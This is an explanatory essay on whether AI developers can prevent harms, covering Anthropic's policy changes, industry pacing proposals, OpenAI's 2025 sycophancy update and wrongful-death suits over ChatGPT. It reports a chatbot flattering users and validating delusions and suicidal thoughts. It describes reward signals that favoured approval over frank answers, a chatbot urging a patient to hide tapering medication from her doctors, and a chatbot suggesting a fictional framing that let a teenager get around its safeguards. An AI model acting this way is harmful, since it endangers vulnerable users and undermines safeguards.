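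This claim goes further than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. They describe cases in which one company's restraint leaves the danger about the same, whereas Anthropic believes its restraint could increase the danger. In an invented example, a careful laboratory adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careless one adds 3. If the careful laboratory stops, the total falls from 4 points to 3, unless the careless one becomes more dangerous as a result, perhaps because nobody else develops good safety methods for it to copy. A pause does net harm only if that increase is more than 1 point. Anthropic may be right, but the effect is very hard to measure, and the company has a commercial interest in believing that the world needs it at the frontier.

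Anthropic's own review of the old policy also counts against the idea that acting alone achieves little. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, that some companies added filters like its own against biological weapons, and that such policies helped to inform new rules in California, New York and the EU. Competitors may have been responding to the same public pressure as Anthropic, so the company can't be sure it caused these changes. But if it did influence other companies by tightening its rules, it may also influence them by loosening those rules.

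The announcement gives three reasons for the change, and only part of one describes something that Anthropic cannot do alone:

- The tests are ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which means the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either.
- Governments have moved slowly, and politicians have put competitiveness and economic growth first.
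- Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible without collective action. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protection against theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

No company can be expected to hold off a foreign intelligence service without its government's help, but a company can stop a training run alone, though the sacrifice may be enormous. Anthropic's reasoning covers both what a company can't do alone and what it can do alone only with great sacrifice.

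The remaining promises about delay depend on competitors. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applies them to "highly capable" models, roughly defined as AI that could replace all the company's research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will also delay until it can match them. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

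That leaves out the case in which a less careful competitor is close behind, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, though it did not promise to, and described that round of changes as mostly clarifications. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

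Anthropic does accept some duties regardless of what other developers do. It says it will keep or strengthen its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, though it says the goals are not hard commitments.

The policy directly covers one society-wide danger, rapid disruptions to the global balance of power, as part of its threshold for automated research. For other concerns, Anthropic refers readers to its rules for users and its research on societal impacts. That research can show how AI affects jobs or politics, but a bad finding about jobs would not trigger a safeguard or a delay under the policy, because its thresholds concern weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

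### Pacing the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in January 2026 that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted that society's institutions were ready for it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He thought the first step should be a law requiring every leading AI company to be open about its safety practices, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If he is right, leaving a problem to new institutions may mean that nobody deals with it in time.

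On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,324. Willison notes that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their reason, quoted in Reece (2026), was that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen oversight.

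Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the workers' open letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Neither company had to change anything to endorse it. The letter was an unusual call for collective action, because companies seldom ask a government for the means to restrain their own industry.

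Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) sums up the view behind the letter as "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But a company in that position would race ahead even if all its competitors slowed down, and Anthropic has promised to match competitors whose safety measures are strong. If it means this, it has an assurance problem, because it is willing to hold back if the others do but can't tell whether they are doing so. Outside inspection can help a lot with an assurance problem, because it supplies the missing evidence without changing what any company wants.

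State lawmakers answered that the companies should not wait for Washington. In a statement of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all the leading laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They said such coordination is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Within the previous six weeks, the laboratories' staff had asked the federal government for help with slowing down. Both requests can be sensible, because the companies could agree on a framework among themselves, but only governments can negotiate with China or bind a company that refuses to join.

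Amodei went further on 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. The evaluators could make the other two steps easier because they can tell companies whether a competitor is keeping its word, although they can't slow that competitor down.

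On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it as they can the auditor requirement in Meta's settlement with the states. Each company can carry out the measures alone, and they concern its own governance, so they bear on structural risk only indirectly.

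### Which duties the companies accept

| Statement | What the company does alone | What waits for others | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety paper by Shah and colleagues | Research on misuse and misalignment | Norms and institutions for structural risks | Limit of scope |
| Removal of persuasion by OpenAI | Rules against political manipulation, investigations of misuse | "Systemic or societal" solutions | Limit of scope and call for collective action |
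| Clause on competitors by OpenAI | Staying more protective than a laxer competitor | Full safeguards, if a competitor releases without them | Acceptance of a duty, with conditions |
| Rules on delay by Anthropic | Delay while clearly ahead | Delay when a less careful competitor is close | Acceptance of a duty when ahead, otherwise call for collective action |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing | Tools for an international slowdown | Call for collective action |
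| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Outside evaluators | Coordination between companies and countries | Acceptance of a duty and call for collective action |
| White House accord | Internal controls, auditor, board committee | Legal enforcement | Acceptance of a duty, voluntary |

The developers do not deny the risk in any of these statements, and Amodei's warnings about it are among the starkest. Social media executives, by contrast, usually began by arguing that the harm was small or had other causes.

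The duties the companies accept are nearly all about catastrophes, such as biological weapons or the loss of control over AI systems. The companies mostly treat slower harms, including persuasion, dependence on AI companions and the loss of trust in information, as out of scope. This does little damage if another team at the company takes up the harm and can change the product. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both say that other teams work on some of these harms, but much depends on whether those teams can delay a launch, as OpenAI's old rule on persuasion could have done.

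## What happened when chatbot makers were blamed for harm to users?

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. That month it also released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Families have since sued OpenAI over suicides, a murder and the death of a woman who stopped taking her epilepsy medicine. Nine states have also sued the company.

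The families' lawsuits are about particular people, but a flaw in one chatbot can hurt many. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to a petition by some of the families' lawyers, published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). If the chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a hypothetical rate, that would be 70,000 people.

Such harm would be widespread but not structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because OpenAI decides how to train ChatGPT and can change that on its own. These cases concern product harm, so even if the families won all of them, that would not show that a developer can prevent mass job loss or an arms race.

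### How training produced flattery

The April update changed GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fueled their anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

The cause lay in the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the simplest version, the company gives each signal a weight and adds up the weighted scores, as platforms do when they rank posts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

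An invented example shows how this can produce flattery. A man asks whether he should spend his savings on a food truck. A frank answer points out that he hasn't budgeted for permits, and a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. The company's main signal, which measures quality, gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9, because people enjoy encouragement. The better-rewarded answer then depends on how much the ratings count:

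| Weight of users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

At 50%, training pushes the model toward flattery on food trucks and other topics, because it reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers have in common. The man also clicks thumbs-up on the day he gets the answer, so his rating can't reflect a bankruptcy a year later.

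The table also suggests how OpenAI could have missed the problem. The company tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. Suppose the ratings start at 30% and two proposed changes each add 10 points. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead. In its early assessment, OpenAI similarly believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

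Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who liked it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used it. But a model rewarded in training for getting thumbs-up will probably get them in a test too, so the test couldn't reveal that approval was the problem.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance, but it did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch. Managers gave the good metrics more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update. OpenAI now calls this decision "the wrong call". The mistake was understandable, because a company that held back every update because someone disliked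 its tone would release very little.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI dealt with much of the problem within four days of starting the rollout, without help from a regulator or a competitor.

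OpenAI then promised to treat personality and other behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. Sycophancy thus gained the status that persuasion had just lost, although OpenAI still decides for itself when a problem is bad enough to block a launch. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with the food truck, but it may not help a lonely person who has come to depend on the chatbot, because he could be satisfied with it for years.

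### Other features the maker controls

Besides reward signals, the families' lawyers list other disputed design choices in their petition to the Superior Court of California: memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms that convey empathy, a habit of prolonging conversations, and constant availability. The petition doesn't measure how much each feature contributes to harm, but OpenAI could test this by changing one feature at a time for a random group of users.

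A chatbot with memory can build on what a user said weeks ago. If a man once wrote that his neighbors were spying on him, later answers may treat the spying as fact. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The company could test a version of memory that stores a user's job and favorite recipes but not his suspicions.

A warm, human manner is harder to judge because it may lead people to trust a chatbot too much, but a cold answer to someone whose father has just died could be worse. OpenAI would have less to lose if ChatGPT stopped offering a further suggestion after each answer. Some conversations would be shorter, which would reduce usage, but people could still ask whatever they wanted.

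Comparisons between models provide the best evidence that makers can change how a chatbot responds in a crisis. In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini tended to support users' delusions, including when users asked about giving up psychiatric drugs. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 broke off such conversations and advised people to seek help, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*, a Russian news report. Because OpenAI's two models behaved very differently, supporting delusions is not an unavoidable feature of chatbots. The comparison covers only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show how many people the better answers would protect.

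### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even without being careless. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. He died two weeks before the April update, so it can't have contributed, and if his parents are right, ChatGPT was already too agreeable before then.

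Matthew Raine says in CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* that his son Adam mentioned suicide 250 to 270 times over seven months, and ChatGPT mentioned it about 1,300 times. OpenAI replied in court that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both counts could be accurate, since some of ChatGPT's mentions may have been warnings. But referring a user to a helpline may do little good if the chatbot then continues as before.

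In its filing, OpenAI calls the death "a tragedy" but says it was "not caused by ChatGPT". Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. This is relevant evidence, and Meta and YouTube used the same kind against Kaley in Los Angeles. But if a jury has to decide whether ChatGPT was a substantial factor, as the Los Angeles jury did with Instagram, an earlier cause won't by itself clear the company. Adam's history also made the chatbot's answers matter more, because teenagers who already think about suicide most need good answers.

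The company's other defense is that any harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which cites NBC News. "Unauthorized" may be accurate if he broke OpenAI's rules for users, and no maker can stop every attempt to get around its safeguards. "Unforeseeable" is much less convincing, because by spring 2025 OpenAI was testing its models' answers to questions about suicide before launch, so it evidently expected people to ask.

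ChatGPT may also have suggested some of the alleged misuse itself. In *Why AI Companies Are Morally More Guilty Than Social Media?*, Bernstein quotes an answer in which the chatbot offered to help if Adam was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". She says he learned to claim that he was. If the quotation fairly represents the whole conversation, he got around the safeguard by following the chatbot's directions.

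The Raines also allege that OpenAI has technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The comparison shows that OpenAI can set firm limits when it wants to. But song lyrics are easier to recognize than despair, and ending the conversation might leave a suicidal boy with nobody to talk to. It would be more reasonable for the chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide methods, whatever reason he gives, while continuing to talk with him and directing him to help.

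On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raine case with 11 others, over the Raines' opposition, and recommended San Francisco for the joint proceedings. He also paused the cases, including further argument over whether the complaints are legally sound, until a coordinating judge took over. He did not address who was at fault. By December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local news site The San Francisco Focal. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (late 2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

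In a related case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him. His estate and hers sued separately, one in federal court and the other in state court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue alongside the state one, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot's design led to the mother's death is a somewhat different question from whether it led to the son's.

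The complaint by Soelberg's estate describes a delusional world that he "was more than ready to believe". The quoted phrase partly supports OpenAI, since a healthier man would probably not have believed it. But it also describes the kind of person for whom an agreeable chatbot is most dangerous.

### Speech or product

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, after her son killed himself. She says one of its chatbots persuaded him to do it. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company. Cases like hers and the Raines' depend heavily on whether a court treats a chatbot's answers as speech or as a product. The First Amendment protects speech, including much bad advice, but a manufacturer must make its products reasonably safe.

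OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow had already told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

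OpenAI's point about factual information is strong when a chatbot repeats what any library holds, because people don't sue libraries for providing it, but weaker when the complaint is about encouragement. If ChatGPT tells a man that his delusions are true, it isn't giving him facts, and OpenAI's choice of reward signals may be part of the reason it responds that way.

Section 230, the defense social media companies relied on most, is also less useful to AI companies because it covers what users post, while ChatGPT writes its own answers. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the law plays a smaller role in chatbot cases, and plaintiffs are likely to focus on product design and what companies said about safety.

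But separating design from content is harder with a chatbot. In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl could set aside the content of the posts, but a chatbot's sycophancy exists only in the words of its answers. A judge who accepts that those words are protected speech might still let families sue over the chatbot's memory or its tendency to prolong conversations, but dismiss the claim about sycophancy, the defect OpenAI has most clearly admitted.

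### The states' lawsuits and the company's figures

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued it on 14 October. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). New Mexico won its first verdict against Meta on similar grounds.

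The eight states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's account of what happened in April 2025 supports carelessness as an explanation instead, which would be easier to prove than intent. The company added a signal it thought useful and gave too little weight to its testers' doubts.

Bernstein argues that AI developers were reckless, not just careless. Social media companies learned about the harm gradually, she says, but AI developers knew from the beginning that human-like chatbots could create emotional dependence. OpenAI's admission that it had discussed sycophancy before the launch gives her argument some support. But knowing that a kind of harm is possible is different from knowing that a particular update will cause it, and the testers had noticed only that something felt off.

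Whether a developer was careless or reckless depends partly on how much it knew about its users. OpenAI has its users' conversations, so it can estimate, as outside researchers can't, how many people show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent each week. If it publishes the estimate, doctors and regulators can judge the size of the problem and ask what the company is doing about it. Meta kept its Mercury experiment internal, and the public learned of it five years later from a court filing.

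A published estimate still wouldn't show how many people the product had harmed. Even a rate of one user in a thousand would be 700,000 people a week among 700 million users, but many of them would have been in crisis without a chatbot, and some may have got good advice from one. Publishing the rate for each version of the model would be more informative, because a jump after an update would be a reason to investigate that update.

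When publication is voluntary, a company that publishes such figures also gives its opponents' lawyers something to quote, while a competitor that never counts has nothing to reveal. A law requiring every large developer to count in the same way would remove that disadvantage and stop each company from choosing the definition that makes it look best.

A week after rolling out the April update, OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts and its decision to launch anyway. It could have kept both quiet, though it had little choice about admitting the flattery, which users could see for themselves. Facebook's comparable decisions about the angry reaction became public through a leak. But OpenAI's account contains no measurements, so readers can't tell how sycophantic the withdrawn version was or how much better the earlier one was.

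### Freedom for adults

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wants to give adults "a lot of freedom" in how they use AI and to trust them to be responsible. Later that year he announced that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions and allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. He said the company had made the chatbot restrictive to be "careful with mental health issues", but that this had burdened the many users without such problems.

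In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) say that Altman was shifting blame from the company that created the risk to its users. They make the same complaint about Character.AI's reminder that its characters aren't real people, and about the line under ChatGPT's answers that tells users to check important information. They worry that warnings take the place of safer design, though they don't claim that users have no responsibility.

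The criticism is partly unfair to Altman. Saying that most adults can handle a product doesn't blame the ones who can't, and rules written for the most vulnerable do burden everyone else. His argument works well for erotica, because an adult who asks for it knows what she is getting, but badly for sycophancy, because users can't see the reward signals and may mistake flattery for sincere agreement.

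In January 2026 Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, asked ChatGPT whether she could take less of her medicine, which she felt was slowing her speech and thinking. According to her parents' lawsuit, GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her dose to zero in about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. She died on 12 February at 31, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app the next day. A spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model the company has since discontinued.

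The New York Times, as summarized by The Insider, found that Wan told the chatbot at least 158 times that she was anxious about coming off the drug. When she asked in her last days whether she should start taking it again, it told her to hold out. Wan was an adult making a decision about her own body, which is the kind of freedom Altman defends, but the chatbot could have respected that freedom without arguing against her doubts.

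Her parents point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid reproducing copyrighted text, whatever the user wants, but leave more room for exceptions on advice about regulated medicines. They want the same hard limit for prescription advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. A complete ban would hurt patients, because OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, and some of them can't easily see a doctor. A rule against helping patients hide a change of medication from their doctors would hurt them far less and might have been enough here.

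Legislators have focused on children. In 2026 California's legislature considered two bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, that would add to the safeguards companies must provide for children who use chatbots. The Raines campaigned for them. Similar protections might have helped Adam, but they would not have helped Wan or Soelberg, who were adults.

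## Does the comparison between platforms and AI developers hold?

When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, many of their claims echoed those that Meta had just settled, as Bernard and Hendrix point out. Writers on technology had been comparing the two industries for more than three years, mostly to argue for regulating chatbots. The comparison can also support a more specific argument about structural risk:

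1. Social media companies said that polarization, misinformation and teenagers' distress were society's problems.
2. The companies turned out to have design levers that could reduce some of those harms.
3. AI developers now say something similar about structural risk.
4. So nobody should accept the developers' claim without evidence that they lack levers of their own.

At most, this argument shows that AI developers' word is not enough. It can't prove them wrong, and even the weaker conclusion depends on how similar they are to social media companies and how much anyone can learn from one precedent.

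### Who makes the comparison

Carlton and Neikrie (2023) compared platforms with AI developers in *To Move Forward with AI*, nine days after Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023. Both worked for groups that wanted to reform social media. They drew three lessons for AI: regulate how companies design products instead of policing content, let outsiders examine the systems, and change the business incentives.

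*Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, predicted that AI companies would come under pressure to put advertising into conversations, and its point about incentives has held up. Many people have learned to scroll past the ads in a feed, but someone who asks a chatbot about mattresses can't easily tell whether it names a brand because the mattress is good or because the manufacturer paid.

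*AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) reports that OpenAI now shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, adds that social networks have to infer people's weaknesses from their behavior, while chatbot users often state them outright. The commercial pressure is already there, though showing advertisements is not the same as selling the answers, which Belli fears most.

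In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) list four choices that they think people got wrong with social media and now face again. Judges and agencies can hold companies to existing rules, Congress can protect privacy, states can tax AI companies, and users can pick better products. Governments make the first three choices and users make the fourth, so the comparison is consistent with a developer's claim that society has to act. Sanders and Schneier add that society failed to act last time.

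In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) warns against overreaction as well as neglect. In the "techlash" of around 2018, public opinion turned against technology companies after scandals over the abuse of user data and interference in elections. Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, says that governments responded to these crises with blunt laws, such as Germany's law on illegal posts. An AI law written in the weeks after a disaster could be just as clumsy.

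Bernstein draws the harshest comparison. She thinks AI developers were reckless from the start, so nobody can expect them to regulate themselves. She reasons that careless people may change course when they see evidence of harm, whereas reckless people have already seen it and gone ahead. OpenAI provided a counterexample when it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, though this was an easy case because the flattery was visible to every user.

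Her argument is about blame, and a company can deserve blame without having much power. A developer may have known for years that its software would replace clerks and still have been unable to save their jobs, because the clerks' employers could buy similar software elsewhere.

### What the platform record supports

A defender of Facebook could say that its executives were mostly right to blame politics and television for America's divisions. In the best experiment on X, removing nine tenths of hostile posts for a week raised people's warmth toward the other party by only two points on a 100-point scale. If the platforms' denials were roughly true, they are a poor warning about AI developers.

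The executives seem to have been right that most of the harm came from elsewhere, but that didn't settle whether they could reduce it. Facebook's change to the "angry" reaction is good evidence that platforms can reduce misinformation. The known ways to reduce polarization have weak effects, and nobody has yet measured whether Meta's changes help teenagers.

Haley Hinkle works at Fairplay, a group that aims to protect children from technology companies. In Bansal and Hendrix's article, she says that by asking a court to approve the changes in its settlement, Meta admits that law enforcers can regulate its design. She is right about that, but Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and a company can agree to hide like counts without believing that this makes anyone happier. The record indicates that the companies could do more to change their platforms' effects than their public statements suggested,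 but that the changes often had less effect than critics hoped.

A company can also avoid finding out about a problem by not measuring it, and then truthfully say it has no evidence that the problem is large. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta director, testified that Meta had one of the world's most sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts but "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of users it suspected were under 13, according to Boston 25 News' *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*. When Australia's law made platforms look for underage users, they found a great many. This may be the lesson that applies best to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on how large any particular effect of social media turned out to be.

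### What AI developers actually claim

The comparison between platforms and AI developers is the weakest step in the argument, because leaving a risk out of a technical paper is not the same as denying it. Shah and colleagues say in a footnote that they limit the paper to severe risks "even though other risks are also important", and they call for common standards to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety". Zuckerberg, by contrast, called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced an election.

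But the reason given for omitting structural risks, that a developer can do less about them, applies to only some of the risks listed. A research team doesn't have to justify its choice of subject, but if the company gives the same reason for having no team work on companion apps that foster dependence, it should have tested some changes to those apps first.

AI developers also warn the public about their own products, which social media companies rarely did. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Dick Durbin told Altman that he couldn't recall large corporations ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Gary Marcus, a scientist who testified beside Altman and has become a fierce critic of him, recounts the exchange in *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*. He adds that OpenAI later supported an Illinois bill that would protect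 AI companies from liability in some disasters. It would cover cases where someone uses a model to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or to cause at least $1 billion in property damage.

A liability shield can be a fair exchange for strict safety duties, so supporting one doesn't prove bad faith. It does show that a general call for regulation is weak evidence of which rules a company will accept. Zuckerberg also asked Congress for regulation in 2021, and the rule he proposed would have done little about polarization. A developer's support for a specific rule that costs it money, or a promise that binds it whatever its rivals do, would be more informative. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit outside evaluators bind them in this way.

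The warnings also mainly concern catastrophes. On everyday harms, AI companies can sound much more like Clegg or Bosworth. Altman told Durbin that companies bear "a lot of responsibility" for their tools, "but tool users do as well." In court, OpenAI has also pointed to what users did. Almost any defendant would argue this way, so its filings are weak evidence of what the company believes. Still, the defense briefs are a closer counterpart to the platforms' disclaimers than the safety papers are.

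### Who wrote the words

Section 230 gave social media companies a legal reason to treat harmful posts as someone else's doing. Two decisions by the same federal judge on 24 March 2026 suggest that AI companies may not have that reason. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) describes both cases, *Bouck* and *Suddeth*, which concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks.

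In *Bouck*, people who had fallen for fraudulent advertisements said that Meta's AI tool had generated images and written some of the false text. The judge refused to apply Section 230, because language the tool added was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs said only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The judge applied Section 230 and dismissed the case, because the fraudsters alone had chosen the content.

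The two decisions are almost a controlled comparison, though a small one. Both were early decisions about what the plaintiffs alleged, not what they had proved. The *Bouck* plaintiffs also lost in June, because federal securities law blocked their state-law claims. A company that loses Section 230 protection can face trial, but that loss does not make it liable.

Many lawyers expect other courts to agree with the judge about AI-written text. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it shouldn't protect chatbot makers, according to Reason magazine. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) reports broad agreement among legal experts that language models won't get the protection platforms have. But as of October 2025, no court had ruled on the question, according to Fortune (2025).

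OpenAI has avoided testing whether Section 230 protects it from liability for what ChatGPT says. When ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to an embezzlement scheme, the company could have relied on Section 230 but instead defended itself under ordinary defamation law, and won. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI didn't want to risk a damaging ruling on Section 230 when it could win without one.

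The platforms' legal protection is shrinking. On 10 April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's case over Instagram's design features go ahead despite Meta's Section 230 defense, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. This ruling and the Los Angeles verdict suggest that platforms and AI developers may end up in a similar legal position on design.

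If chatbot makers are easier to sue, they have a stronger reason than Facebook had in 2016 to fix a harmful product before anyone forces them to. We would then have somewhat less need to be suspicious of them over harms like sycophancy. But the threat of lawsuits does little to reduce structural risk. Adam Raine's parents could sue over their son's death, but nobody can sue in the same way over an arms race, because no single company's decision caused it and no particular person can show that it injured them.

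A platform can reorder or remove posts, but its users write them. Vykhrest notes that advanced AI systems themselves generate text, make decisions and act, so a developer should have more control over what its system produces than Facebook had over what its users posted. The developer has less control when it sells a model to other firms that build their own products on it. If a small company turns a general model into a flirtatious companion and it harms someone, both firms could have prevented the harm, and each can blame the other.

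### Harms that nobody can measure yet

Facebook had existed for 17 years when Haugen copied her documents, and researchers could compare countries, age groups and years. Mass unemployment from AI and a catastrophe from a rushed release are partly forecasts, and a developer can't test how much a design change would reduce a harm that hasn't happened.

Shah and colleagues face the same problem with misuse and misalignment. They call it an "evidence dilemma" because people have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the dangerous capability. If that justifies work on misaligned systems that don't yet exist, it also justifies some work on structural risks. But while a developer can build a filter to block requests for help with poisoning someone, nobody knows which product change, if any, would protect a country's wages. For now, the dilemma supports research into possible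 interventions better than it supports any particular one.

AI developers also have an advantage in timing. According to Schneier on Security, the one big difference from social media is that "it's not too late". AI companies have moved faster on children's safety, for example. OpenAI introduced accounts for teenagers about four years after launching ChatGPT, while Meta, which bought Instagram in 2012, did not introduce them there until 2024, according to Associated Press' *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026). However, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which makes OpenAI's four-year delay less impressive.

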